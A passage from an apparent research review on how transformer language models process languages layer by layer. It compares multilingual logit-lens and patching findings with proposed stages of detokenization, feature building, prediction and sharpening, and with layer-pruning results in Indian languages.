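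Martins and Dunn's results refute the idea that the middle layers are free of language. Their suggestion to describe layers by how strongly they express language seems right. Their further claim that language "remains the major factor organizing the embedding space" does not follow from the test with centres, because that test would succeed even with the tiny offset in the last row of the first table. They acknowledge that language-neutral concepts may exist in the same layers. The evidence for shared concept directions comes mainly from patching and features, and their tests don't affect it.

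Even the model they used shows evidence of sharing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that in Llama 3.2 1B, features shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers, while features for a single language were mostly in the middle to late layers. Harrasse and colleagues had also found that sharing peaks in the middle of this model.

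In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) tested which layers need to change for a model to learn a new language. They trained only some of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B on 52,000 instructions machine-translated into Javanese, and did the same for Sundanese. Training the last ten layers was enough for translating words into the new language, while training the first ten gave no gain. For translating out of it, it was the first layers that mattered. Training only the four layers at each end performed within 2 to 3 percent of training all 32.

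When Salim and colleagues trained the eight central layers instead, the model translated words about as badly as before training. So the middle layers could process Javanese without any change, which fits the idea that languages share concept directions. They did not check whether the middle-layer states for Javanese text were recognisably Javanese, so those states could also have contained a large language offset.

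### Does the language part change the answers?

*LinguaMap* gives evidence that later layers can use the language information in the states they receive. When Qwen-3-32B got English instructions with an exam question in another language, it answered in the language of the question only 8 percent of the time. The figure rose to 99.6 percent after the researchers trained just the last two layers on answers in the right language. The lower layers did not change, so the last two must have picked up the language of the question from states that the original model produced.

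Processing a question in its own language may also have a cost. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions in many languages. At every fourth layer, they used the logit lens to compare the answer options in the language of the question with the same options in English:

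r = log( p(options in the question's language) / p(options in English) )

In the smaller models, such as Gemma 2 9B, r was negative in the middle layers, the familiar lean toward English. In Gemma 2 27B, it was positive from layer 22 on. Languages with a higher r generally had lower accuracy, and the model was less likely to answer a question correctly in them when it had done so in another language. On a commonsense task in ten languages, the correlation between r and accuracy was about −0.9 in all three Qwen models.

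These correlations don't show that language-specific processing causes the errors, since a lack of training text could again explain both. They were also weaker in some of the larger models. On reading comprehension, r did not correlate with how consistently Qwen 2.5 32B answered across languages.

Lim and colleagues therefore also intervened by adding a steering vector towards English in a middle layer. They computed the vector for each language from the last token's states on parallel questions. Adding it made Gemma 2 2B more accurate and more likely to give the same answers as in English, while subtracting it made the model worse. Later layers evidently use the part of the state that the vector changes. That part may include more than language, though, because the model also handles English questions best. The larger models gained little, and on two of the three tasks Qwen 2.5 32B seemed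 to become more consistent but less accurate.

The finding that larger models keep languages further apart seems to contradict Lindsey and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model. Both could be true, since a model can add shared features and widen the gap between languages along other directions. The studies also used different models and measures. Llama 3.2 1B is smaller than any model that Lim and colleagues tested, so its results can't show how the separation changes with size. Martins and Dunn list tests on models of other sizes and designs as future work.

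## What is the general scheme of processing stages, and what supports it?

A model has to convert between tokens and meanings even when all its text is English. For example, a tokenizer may cut "stragglers" into "st", "rag" and "glers", and none of these fragments has the meaning of the word. If the middle layers work with meanings, earlier layers have to join the fragments, and later layers have to break the next word into fragments. The evidence for this general scheme comes mostly from English text and doesn't depend on translation.

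### Neurons that join words and split them

The terms detokenization and retokenization go back to *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic that tried to make single neurons easier to interpret. The researchers changed the activation function, which turns the input of a neuron into its activity, to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x contains the inputs to all neurons in a layer, so large inputs suppress small ones. For instance, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). With this change, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear pattern rose from 35 to 60 percent, although the gain was much smaller in the largest model.

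Elhage and colleagues then looked through neurons in models with 16 to 64 layers and found different kinds at different depths:

- Many early neurons respond to words made of several tokens. One is active on "ing" when it follows "Trend". Others respond to the character "<" only in Python code, or only in XML.
- Middle neurons respond to more abstract properties. One is active on numbers only when they count people.
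- Some late neurons help to write words out. One in the last layer is active on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps to spell "stragglers". Another is active on "n" and promotes "app", as in "nappies".

These are hand-picked examples from models with an unusual activation function, and Elhage and colleagues call the overall pattern very preliminary. The late neurons are also open to a simpler explanation. A neuron that promotes "rag" after "st" could just encode that "rag" often follows "st", without representing the whole word.

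### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, developed the idea into a scheme of four stages. They first tested how much each layer matters in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. In one experiment they deleted a layer by setting its output to zero. In the other they swapped two neighbouring layers. If h is the hidden state before the two layers, and f and g are what they compute, the results are

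normal order: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

swapped order: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

The two sums are nearly equal if neither layer depends much on what the other has just added. This was often true, as the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions without further training. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

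The middle layers of these models are therefore more interchangeable than the first and last ones, but this doesn't show that early layers join tokens into words. Lad and colleagues think that removing the first layer does damage because that layer works as an extension of the table of token vectors, converting each token into the form that all later layers use. This conversion could be necessary even if every word were a single token.

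### Four stages and the measurements behind them

Lad and colleagues measured what happens at each depth in 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They mostly used a million tokens from a public text collection, and propose the following stages.

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed job | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
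| Detokenization | first layers | join nearby tokens into words and names | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | up to about half depth | build up features of meaning | probes for word meaning improve, but the logit lens remains uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | from about half depth | turn features into likely next tokens | the logit lens becomes more certain, and prediction neurons appear |
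| Residual sharpening | last layers | remove features and tokens that no longer fit | suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

For the first stage, they measured the share of each token's attention that goes to the tokens just before it, such as the previous five. This share was high in the early layers and fell with depth. They also found individual heads that seem to join tokens into words. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 makes the last token of a word like "refurbishments" attend most strongly to the word's first token, and it doesn't do this for random tokens.

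The evidence for feature engineering comes partly from a probe that predicted whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers of all the models, but only at around 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Lad and colleagues also rely on earlier studies that located facts, sentiment and time in the middle layers. The logit lens's prediction was still uncertain in these layers, so the meanings were present before the model had turned them into a prediction of the next token.

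At about half depth, the entropy of the lens's prediction began to fall steadily, and the prediction moved closer to the final one. The lens had also started to show words at about this depth when Llama 2 was given translation prompts.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

The last two stages rest mainly on two types of MLP neuron. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector w to the hidden state. Multiplying w by the unembedding matrix U gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token:

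effect = U · w

Most neurons slightly change the scores of many tokens. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a few tokens a lot and hardly changes the rest. For example, it might add 3 points to "running" and "singing" and almost nothing to 32,000 other tokens. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of a few tokens in the same way. Two statistics identify both types automatically. Kurtosis is high for both because a few of their score changes lie far from all the others. Skewness is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons.

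Prediction neurons start to appear around the middle of the model and are most common at a relative depth of about 0.85. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. Each type made up at most about 3 percent of a layer's neurons in the GPT-2 models, 10 percent in Pythia and 25 percent in Phi.

This definition counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron at half depth may influence the next token just as much by activating later neurons, but the statistics would not include this indirect effect. So the counts show where neurons start to affect output tokens directly, which is not quite the same as where the model forms its prediction.

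Lad and colleagues tested the sharpening stage more directly by running each layer in a block of five twice, so that part of the order became 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7. Repeating layers in the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the final prediction more than repeating earlier layers did. Lower entropy only means that the model is more confident, but repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of depth also improved its scores on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that the late layers narrow down the prediction, but it doesn't show whether they do so by removing obsolete features, as the name of the stage implies.

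### How fragments become words

Detokenization is the best-tested part of the scheme. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether Llama 2 7B represents words differently from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the fragments, keeping word beginnings first and word endings last. A classifier that compared hidden states at the last token told words from nonwords with 89 percent accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61 percent. Common combinations of fragments would have helped the classifier at both positions, so its higher accuracy at the last token seems to depend on the word being complete.

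They then tested whether the last token's state identifies the word:

1. They split single-token words artificially, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the hidden state at "ts" was closest to the model's own input vector for "cats". At layer 15, this worked for more than 80 percent of words.
2. They introduced typing errors, which also break words into fragments. The state matched the correctly spelled word in about 40 percent of cases.
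3. For words that have no single token, they inserted the last token's state into the prompt "Repeat this word twice", in place of the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64 percent of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input.

The test could not recover about 23 percent of the multi-token words from any layer. Those words may have no unified representation, or the test may fail to extract it.

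Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first collects a word's fragments at its last token, and the MLPs then retrieve the word from a kind of internal dictionary. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a multi-token word attended more to the tokens before it than a single-token word did, and in later layers it attended less. For 85 percent of words, an MLP added a vector that promoted the full word, usually before the word could be read from the hidden state.

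Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that part of this is visible in GPT-2 without running the model at all. At the first layer, the input at position i is simply a token vector e_i plus a position vector p_i. The attention score for position i and an earlier position j therefore becomes

score(i, j) = (e_i·W·e_j + p_i·W·p_j + p_i·W·e_j + e_i·W·p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (b·e_j + b·p_j) / σ_j

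W and b come from the attention head's weights, and the σ terms come from normalisation. The term e_i·W·e_j describes how strongly the head links two tokens regardless of their positions in the text. For "iens", two of the 12 heads rank "sap" highest, as in "sapiens". For "Jackson", one head ranks "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" at the top.

Kamoda and colleagues scored each head by how reliably it ranks tokens that actually precede a given token above other tokens. The best head scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, but several scored below 0.5. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. So the first layer attends to tokens that are both close and related, as joining word fragments requires. The weights alone can't show whether this produces a usable word, and the study covered only this layer of one model.

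### Attention and the MLP do different jobs

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to separate the two steps. They also split single-token words and measured success by how similar the last fragment's state was to the intact word's state near the end of the model. This measure corresponds well to behaviour, since the model predicted the same next token as for the intact word in 78 percent of the most successful fifth of splits and 24 percent of the least successful fifth. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B continued with words like "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft", as if the "d" had started a new word.

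They built pairs of words that share one fragment. In the first type, such as "po|or" and "err|or", the last fragment is the same, so only the first can distinguish the words. They copied the attention output of layer 1, counting from 0, from the run with "poor" into the run with "error". On average, such copies raised the similarity to the copied word from 0.43 to about 0.71, closing 53 percent of the gap to the 0.95 of a successful run. Copying between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6 percent of the gap, so the effect is mostly specific to joining fragments into words.

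In the second type, the two words share their first fragment, as in "fo|lder" and "fo|od". Copying the attention output closed 1 percent of the gap, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53 percent. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier fragment to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the last fragment.

Busigin and Pinter argue against Kaplan and colleagues' proposal that the MLP looks words up in a dictionary. When they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This argument seems weak to me because adding more of any fixed vector changes the hidden state smoothly, even if the MLP found that vector by a lookup. Scaling the MLP's input would be a better test.

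Longer words take more layers, but not in proportion to their length. The state at a word's last token contained most of the necessary information by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. Tokens in the middle of a word pass information along, each about one layer later than the one before. Kaplan and colleagues could often read a split word only from layer 8 on, but they were looking for a state that resembles the word's input vector. Patching tests whether later layers can already use the information, which may well happen earlier.

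Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The number of layers needed depended on how a model represents token positions. Models with rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, needed 1 to 5 layers. Models that add a trained vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed 5 to 10. BLOOM, which uses a third method, fell in between. Neither model size nor tokenizer explained the difference. Rotary encoding may let a head attend to exactly the previous token in a single step because it makes distances directly available, but nobody has tested this explanation.

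All of these words are English and have a single-token version. Detokenization probably matters most for names, technical terms and rare words, but these have no single-token version to compare with. The best evidence for them is still the repetition test by Kaplan and colleagues, which failed for almost a quarter of words.

### Turning words back into tokens

Retokenization has much less support. The four stages that Lad and colleagues propose don't include it as such. Two of them, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening, describe how a model settles on the next token, which it has to do whether or not it represents the whole word that token belongs to. To support retokenization, a study would have to show that a model represents the coming word as a unit and then outputs its fragments one by one.

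The repetition test shows that Llama 2 can write the three tokens of "unhappiness" from a single vector. But the vector stays in the prompt, so the model can use it again for each token. A more direct hint comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who added joined representations of multi-token words to the model's input and output vocabulary without changing its parameters. The model used the new entries when generating text, and its performance didn't suffer. For this to work, the final hidden state must point towards the whole word and not only its first token.

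Gupta and colleagues studied answers of one, two or three tokens, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty. They used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which each correct token ranked near the top. The first token reached that rank in the deepest layers, and the second and third did so much earlier. The model may settle on the whole name while producing "New", but "York" is also easy to guess once "New" has been produced. The result also fits poorly with the idea that retokenization is a late stage, because if shallower layers can already predict the later tokens, the last layers have little left to do.

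One could settle whether the model works from a representation of the whole word by taking two words that share a first fragment and switching the planned word from one to the other while the model produces that fragment. If the second fragment also changed, the model would have been using such a representation.

### Averages and individual tokens

Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may contribute to several stages. Their measurements are also averages over many tokens, and individual tokens may follow different paths.

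Averaging over tokens can make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose the entropy of the lens's prediction is 12 bits until a token settles and 0 bits afterwards. If three tokens settle at layers 8, 16 and 24, their average entropy falls from 12 bits to 8, then 4, then 0.

Gupta and colleagues found that models begin to predict punctuation and words like "the" or "of" correctly in early to middle layers, and nouns, verbs and adjectives much later. The position of the prediction stage therefore depends on the word being predicted, and a token such as "of" may skip most of the feature engineering stage.

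Gupta and colleagues also found two steps without using a lens. They patched states from a task that labels a review as positive or negative into a multiple-choice exam question. With patches from early layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. With patches from beyond a certain layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. Up to that layer, the model could still work out which answers were allowed, and the later layers chose among them.

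### Later tests of the stages

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar change at half depth in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. For each layer, they divided the length of the vector the layer adds by the length of the hidden state. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Skipping a first-half layer for earlier tokens greatly changed the computations for later tokens, but skipping a second-half layer hardly affected them. The second-half layers still mattered for the current prediction, so they seem mostly to refine the prediction of the next token. The logit lens began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth. Most of these results come from ten mathematics problems, but they agree with one another and with the depth at which prediction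 ensembling starts.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the states of a deep Qwen model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as expected if the stages stretch in deeper models. Detokenization may be an exception, since Busigin and Pinter found that its length depends on position encoding, not model size.

The 2025 study by Csordás and colleagues casts doubt on the feature engineering stage. If models built complex features step by step, they should use more layers for harder questions. The study found no such pattern, either with more difficult mathematics or with questions that combine several facts.

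*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a competing account in which models mix information between tokens in the first 20 percent of layers, compress it until 85 percent of the way through, and refine it in the rest. The middle phase starts when the hidden state of the first token, usually a special marker for the beginning of the text, grows in magnitude by a factor of a thousand or more. Many attention heads then attend almost entirely to this token, which carries little information, so less passes between the other tokens.

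Compression here means that the hidden states of all tokens in a text, taken together, lie mostly along one direction. Let c be the squared length of the first token's state divided by the total for all the others, and let α, from 0 to 1, measure how closely the others align with it. The share of the total that lies along the main direction is then at least

(c + α) / (c + 1)

If c is 99, the share is at least 99 percent even when α is 0, so one very large vector is enough to produce compression, whatever happens to the other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in Llama 3 8B, where removing the first MLP's contribution to the first token prevented both the compression and the concentration of attention. But the measure provides little evidence on whether the model discards redundant information about the remaining tokens, as their theory proposes.

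The two schemes also describe attention differently. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report broad attention in early layers and local attention in late ones, whereas Lad and colleagues found that attention is most local early and becomes less so with depth. Part of the disagreement may come from how they measure attention. Attention spread evenly over the five previous tokens is broad by one measure, because no single token dominates, and local by the other, because all five are nearby. This can't explain why they disagree about whether attention becomes more or less local in late layers.

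Whether the compressed middle phase appears depends on a model's design. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) observed all three phases in a standard transformer, but two altered forms of attention appeared to replace the abrupt middle phase with more gradual filtering. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined models that run the same layers several times and found no consistent compression. It also notes that Llama models can mix information between tokens heavily in their middle layers, where mixing should stop according to the compression account.

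## Do the multilingual layers follow the general scheme?

The multilingual experiments suggest that models go from tokens to meanings and back, much as in the general scheme, except that the input and output tokens can belong to different languages. If the multilingual path and the general scheme describe the same process, results from translation prompts should also hold for plain English text, and many errors in less-resourced languages would be ordinary failures of the last stages. Both lines of research report the depths at which these steps happen, so one can compare them directly.

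### The depths side by side

| Step | Text | Models | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments joined into words | English | twelve models | complete by 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Lens shows no meaningful word | translation prompts | Llama 2 70B | up to 0.50 |
| Patch switches the output to English | several languages | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41–0.56 |
| Content reaches the last token | several languages | the same three | 0.44–0.59 |
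| Next-token prediction starts to form | mostly English | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi and others | about 0.5 |
| English word leads in the lens | translation prompts | Llama 2 70B | 0.51–0.88 |
| Patch switches the output to other languages | several languages | the same three | 0.71–0.88 |
| Prediction neurons most common | mostly English | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi and others | about 0.85 |
| Chinese word leads in the lens | translation prompts | Llama 2 70B | 0.89–1.00 |
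| Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons | mostly English | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi and others | last few layers |

The first row comes from Busigin and Pinter, the other rows on English text from Lad and colleagues, the Llama 2 rows from Wendler and colleagues, and the patching rows from *Language Defaults Before Content*. No study has measured all of these steps in one model, so a difference of 0.05 means little. Llama 2 7B has the best coverage. Its attention and MLP start joining fragments at layer 1 of 32. The output language reaches the last token at about layer 12 and the concept at about layer 16, and Chinese overtakes English only near the end.

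The rows also describe different positions in the text. Busigin and Pinter looked at the last fragment of a word, whereas the Llama 2 figures come from the quotation mark that opens the answer and the patching figures from a colon. A quotation mark has no fragments to join, and the lens can't detect "flower" in its hidden state until attention has brought the concept over from an earlier position. That delay probably explains some of the long, empty first phase in Llama 2.

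### Why they look alike

The English phase in Llama 2 70B begins at 0.51 of the model's depth, close to where predictions start to form in English text, and ends at 0.88, close to where prediction neurons peak. The explanations also match. Wendler and colleagues' account of the first phase covers detokenization and feature engineering, and both groups suggest that the last layers discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

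The agreement at half depth is weaker evidence than the agreement near 0.85. Both groups found the half-depth boundary with the same measure, the entropy of the logit lens's prediction, so their agreement there mainly shows that the lens becomes informative at about this depth in any language. The agreement near 0.85 comes from two different measures, the number of neurons that promote particular tokens and the language of the most probable word.

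Anthropic's researchers considered the overlap of features between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku consistent with detokenization and retokenization. It is, but the overlap would rise and then fall with depth even if the late layers never split a word into fragments. The last layers have to raise the probability of particular tokens, and most tokens belong to one language, which alone would make late features language-specific.

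Lad and colleagues cite the three phases of Llama 2 as related work, alongside other studies that suggest a preferred order of computation. They also cite the phases as support for the feature engineering stage, where representations become more abstract. However, the English phase occurs at the same depth as the later stage, in which the model turns features into predictions.

They also speculate that the second half of a model mirrors the first, with the first half building up complex representations and the second clearing them away. GPT-2 shows an odd burst of attention in its final layer. They tentatively attribute this to its use of one matrix for both input and output tokens, which would force the two ends to look alike. Multilingual experiments are a good test of the mirror idea because they can change one end without the other. In the Javanese training experiments, the first layers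 mattered for translating out of the language and the last for translating into it, which fits the mirror idea rather well.

If the general scheme is right, English text also has to be converted from tokens to meanings, so its hidden states should move on the way to the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* tested this by comparing the path of the average English hidden state with a straight line from layer 1 to layer 10. In every model studied, the average moved, but not in a straight line. The researchers therefore looked for neurons that move other languages towards the position of English at each layer, rather than towards one fixed point.

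Experiments that delete knowledge from a model also support a shared middle. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1 to forget certain facts by intervening at a single layer, using examples in only some languages. The result depended heavily on the layer:

- At layer 2, the model forgot the facts in all seven languages, but it also lost facts it was supposed to keep. Accuracy on those fell from 58 to 1 percent in German and from 62 to 0 percent in Italian, neither of which was in the training examples.
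- At layer 9, accuracy on the unwanted facts fell to 2 percent or less in all seven languages, while accuracy on the others stayed at 49 percent in German and 61 percent in Italian. Layer 16 also worked well.
- At layer 30, the model did not forget.

Layer 9 is in the first half of every Llama-3.1 model, so several languages already share a representation of knowledge at a depth where the logit lens normally shows nothing useful.

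### Where the fit is poor

Detokenization ends by a depth of 0.3 at the latest, but the first multilingual phase lasts until 0.5. Letting the first phase include feature engineering removes this mismatch but creates another later in the model. The English phase then lines up with the stage in which finished features become candidate tokens, whereas Wendler and colleagues describe the English phase as a concept space.

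The "concept space" and "prediction" stages can overlap. The erasure experiment suggests that models represent meanings in a shared form well before halfway, where the lens can't detect them. English words would then become readable at about 0.5 because the concepts start to affect the output vocabulary there, and the model could keep refining the concepts at the same time. Lad and colleagues allow for this overlap by describing the boundaries between stages as fuzzy. If the stages overlap, a diagram with three separate blocks is misleading.

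Choosing a target language has no obvious counterpart in the general scheme, which is based mostly on English text, where the language of the next word is almost never in doubt. The closest is choosing between synonyms or spellings, such as "colour" and "color", and nobody has shown that models make that choice at a fixed depth.

The end of the English phase also doesn't look much like sharpening. In Llama 2, the entropy of the lens's prediction rises slightly as probability moves from the English word to the Chinese one, whereas a model that was only discarding information it no longer needed should become more certain. But Lad and colleagues also saw entropy rise on ordinary text in the last layers of some Pythia models, and attributed it to the model making overconfident predictions less confident. The rise in Llama 2 may therefore have nothing to do with languages.

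Another difference is that the language cues in Claude 3.5 Haiku's antonym circuit arise in the first few layers but mainly matter much later, when the model picks a word. *When Less Language is More* reports something similar in several other models. Removing the language-specific part of the hidden states in the middle layers improved accuracy on multilingual maths problems in every model, while removing it in the upper layers often made the models worse at answering in the right language.

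This is compatible with the general scheme, because any layer can read what a much earlier layer wrote into the residual stream. But it contradicts a stricter version in which each stage works only on the previous stage's output. Most evidence for the stages comes from averages over many tokens, which would not reveal a cue that skips half of the model's layers.

### Three readings of the resemblance

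The simplest reading, which could be called the same-scheme reading, is that multilingual processing follows the general scheme, and the experiments just use different languages for input and output. On this view, "flower" and 花 are competing candidates, like "big" and "large", and the last layers select between them as they would between any two words.

On one reading, the multilingual layers follow the general scheme but add a late step that chooses the output language, which English text mostly doesn't need. *The Latin Substrate* reports that when a model rewrites words from one script in another, Latin-letter spellings appear in its last ten layers. There may therefore be a further step before the model produces the native script.

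The multilingual layers may resemble the general scheme only because any network that reads and writes tokens will look more token-like at its ends than in its middle. If so, the details would depend on the model's size, design and training text.

| Test | Same scheme | Extra step | Loose resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one layer at a time | Similar damage by depth in every language, apart from how finely the tokenizer splits words | Deleting layers at about 0.7 to 0.9 hurts other languages much more than English | No common pattern across models |
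| Look for neurons that suppress English candidates | The neurons that discard unwanted words in English text also discard "flower" | Other neurons push English words down as a group, only when the answer is in another language | Some models suppress English words, others only promote the target word |
| Remove subword tokens | More layers for joining and spelling, with the shared middle intact | The same, plus a late choice of language at a similar depth | The order of the steps may change |

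Some evidence counts against the idea that the multilingual layers follow the general scheme. In Gemma 3 4B, patching the last token at layer 24 with a state from a prompt that asked for English put 76 percent of the outputs into English. Patches at the same layer to switch from Nynorsk to Swedish, or from Ukrainian to Russian, worked in only 6 to 7 percent of cases, and up to 3 percent of outputs were already in the new language without a patch. Ordinary competition between candidate words would not obviously make English so much easier to select than Swedish. But, as before, failed patches at the last token are hard to interpret.

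Differences between models give some support to the view that the multilingual layers only loosely resemble the general scheme. The late choice of language took effect at a relative depth of 0.71 in Gemma and 0.88 in Qwen, a wide gap for a step that is meant to be general. Lim and colleagues also found that larger models move into regions specific to individual languages, while smaller ones stay close to English. By contrast, the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model matched best at the same relative depth, so general processing seems to stretch fairly evenly as models get deeper.

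The extra-step reading currently fits best, partly because it is easier to fit. It keeps everything the same-scheme reading gets right and adds one step where that reading fits worst. The tests in the table could count against it, but none seems to have been run in full.

### Deleting layers, one language at a time

There seems to be no published study that deletes single layers, as Lad and colleagues did, and compares the damage between languages. Such a study could measure perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For language ℓ and layer j, the damage would be

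D(ℓ, j) = log PPL(ℓ, without j) − log PPL(ℓ, intact)

The extra-step reading predicts that D(Hindi, j) − D(English, j) is largest at relative depths of about 0.7 to 0.9. The same-scheme reading predicts no peak there, but allows a gap in the early layers for languages whose words split into many fragments, such as Arabic.

The nearest existing test comes from research on making models smaller. Pandhare and Dhoka (2026), in *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models*, studied a common way of choosing which layers to delete. It scores each layer by how much it turns the hidden state:

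influence = 1 − average cos(h_before, h_after)

A layer that turns hidden states by 10 degrees scores 0.015, and one that turns them by 20 degrees scores 0.06. Engineers then delete the lowest-scoring layers. They usually compute the scores on English text, and Pandhare and Dhoka wanted to know whether the same layers also score low in Hindi, Marathi and Tamil.

They used 200 Wikipedia articles per language and three small models. They left out the last layer, divided the rest into early, middle and late thirds, and compared each language's scores with the English ones. They report the difference in the late third and how much larger it is than the difference in the middle third. The middle column below follows from those two figures.

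| Model | Language | Tokens per word | Influence compared with English, middle third | Influence compared with English, late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hindi | 5.0 | +2% | +51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Marathi | 6.7 | +5% | +55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Tamil | 9.6 | −3% | +39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 2.9 | −3% | +20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Marathi | 4.0 | −3% | +31.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Tamil | 11.6 | −18% | +25.3% |
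| Gemma-2-2B | Hindi | 2.2 | +4% | +21.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Marathi | 3.4 | +5% | +36.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Tamil | 4.3 | +5% | +24.5% |

In eight of the nine cases, the middle layers do almost the same amount of work in the other language as in English, while the late layers do clearly more. One would expect this if the middle layers are shared and the late layers have extra work to do outside English.

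Spelling words out in tokens could explain some of the extra work, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. English words average about 1.5 tokens in these models, far fewer than words in the other three languages, so turning a meaning back into tokens may take more work in those languages even without a separate choice of language. But if this were the whole explanation, Tamil should show the largest late difference in every model, since its words split into the most tokens, and Marathi shows the largest instead.

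Pandhare and Dhoka then deleted six of Qwen's 28 layers, using the scores to choose which ones. With the scores for the three Indian languages, they chose layer 13 instead of layer 26 (counting from 0), which they had chosen with the English scores. Deleting the layers chosen with English raised perplexity in the Indian languages by 88.9 percent on average. When they averaged the scores over English, Hindi and Marathi, they kept layer 26, and the increase was only 30.8 percent. Averaging also helped Gemma, including in Tamil, which was not part of the average.

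The results for Llama were different. When two of its 16 layers were deleted, choosing them by the averaged scores helped Hindi and Marathi but made perplexity in Tamil about 17.5 times as high as choosing them by the English scores did. Deleting more layers ruined the model with either set of scores. A 16-layer model probably has few layers to spare, and choosing layers by influence score did worse than choosing them at random when two or four were deleted.

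These results somewhat support the extra-step reading, but they don't isolate it. The main comparison is between deleting two different sets of layers within one language, but testing the readings requires deleting the same layers across languages. The Indian languages also all use non-Latin scripts, so the late layers may be doing extra work for the script rather than the language. Adding Spanish or German would help separate the two. Pandhare and Dhoka consider a shared middle with language-specific late layers plausible but unproven.

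A finer version of the test removes features instead of layers. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removed the two most language-specific features for one language at one layer at a time. This made predictions much worse in that language than in others, and the damage varied greatly with the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several French features together did more damage to French than their separate effects would suggest, and other languages showed no such effect. The researchers had picked the features for being specific to one language, so damage limited to that language is hardly surprising.

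### What makes the English word lose

To output 花 rather than "flower", a model's late layers could raise the score of 花, lower the score of "flower", or do both. The probabilities from a lens can't distinguish these cases. Suppose "flower" has a score of 10 and 花 a score of 8. Adding 5 to 花 gives 10 and 13, and subtracting 5 from "flower" gives 5 and 8. In both cases the gap is 3, so 花 is about 20 times as likely as "flower". Comparing each word's score with that of an unrelated word shows which of the two changed.

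In the general scheme, suppression neurons lower token scores and can act on a whole class of tokens. Lad and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from single neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers based on suppression neurons did best, about as well as the model itself. English words might be another class that suppression neurons can act on.

However, the usual search for suppression neurons would probably miss one that acts on English in general, because it selects neurons whose effects on token scores have high kurtosis. A neuron that lowers the scores of 3 tokens out of 32,000 and leaves the rest alone has a kurtosis of over 10,000. One that lowers the scores of 30 percent of the vocabulary by the same amount has a kurtosis of about 1.8, compared with 3 for a bell curve. To find the neurons that the extra-step reading predicts, a search would need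 to compare each neuron's average effect on English tokens with its average effect on the rest.

Nobody seems to have done this. Nie and colleagues came closest, in their study of Llama 3 8B switching to English by mistake. They scored each neuron by how much it contributes to the wrong-language token w:

importance = log p(w | h + A + v) − log p(w | h + A)

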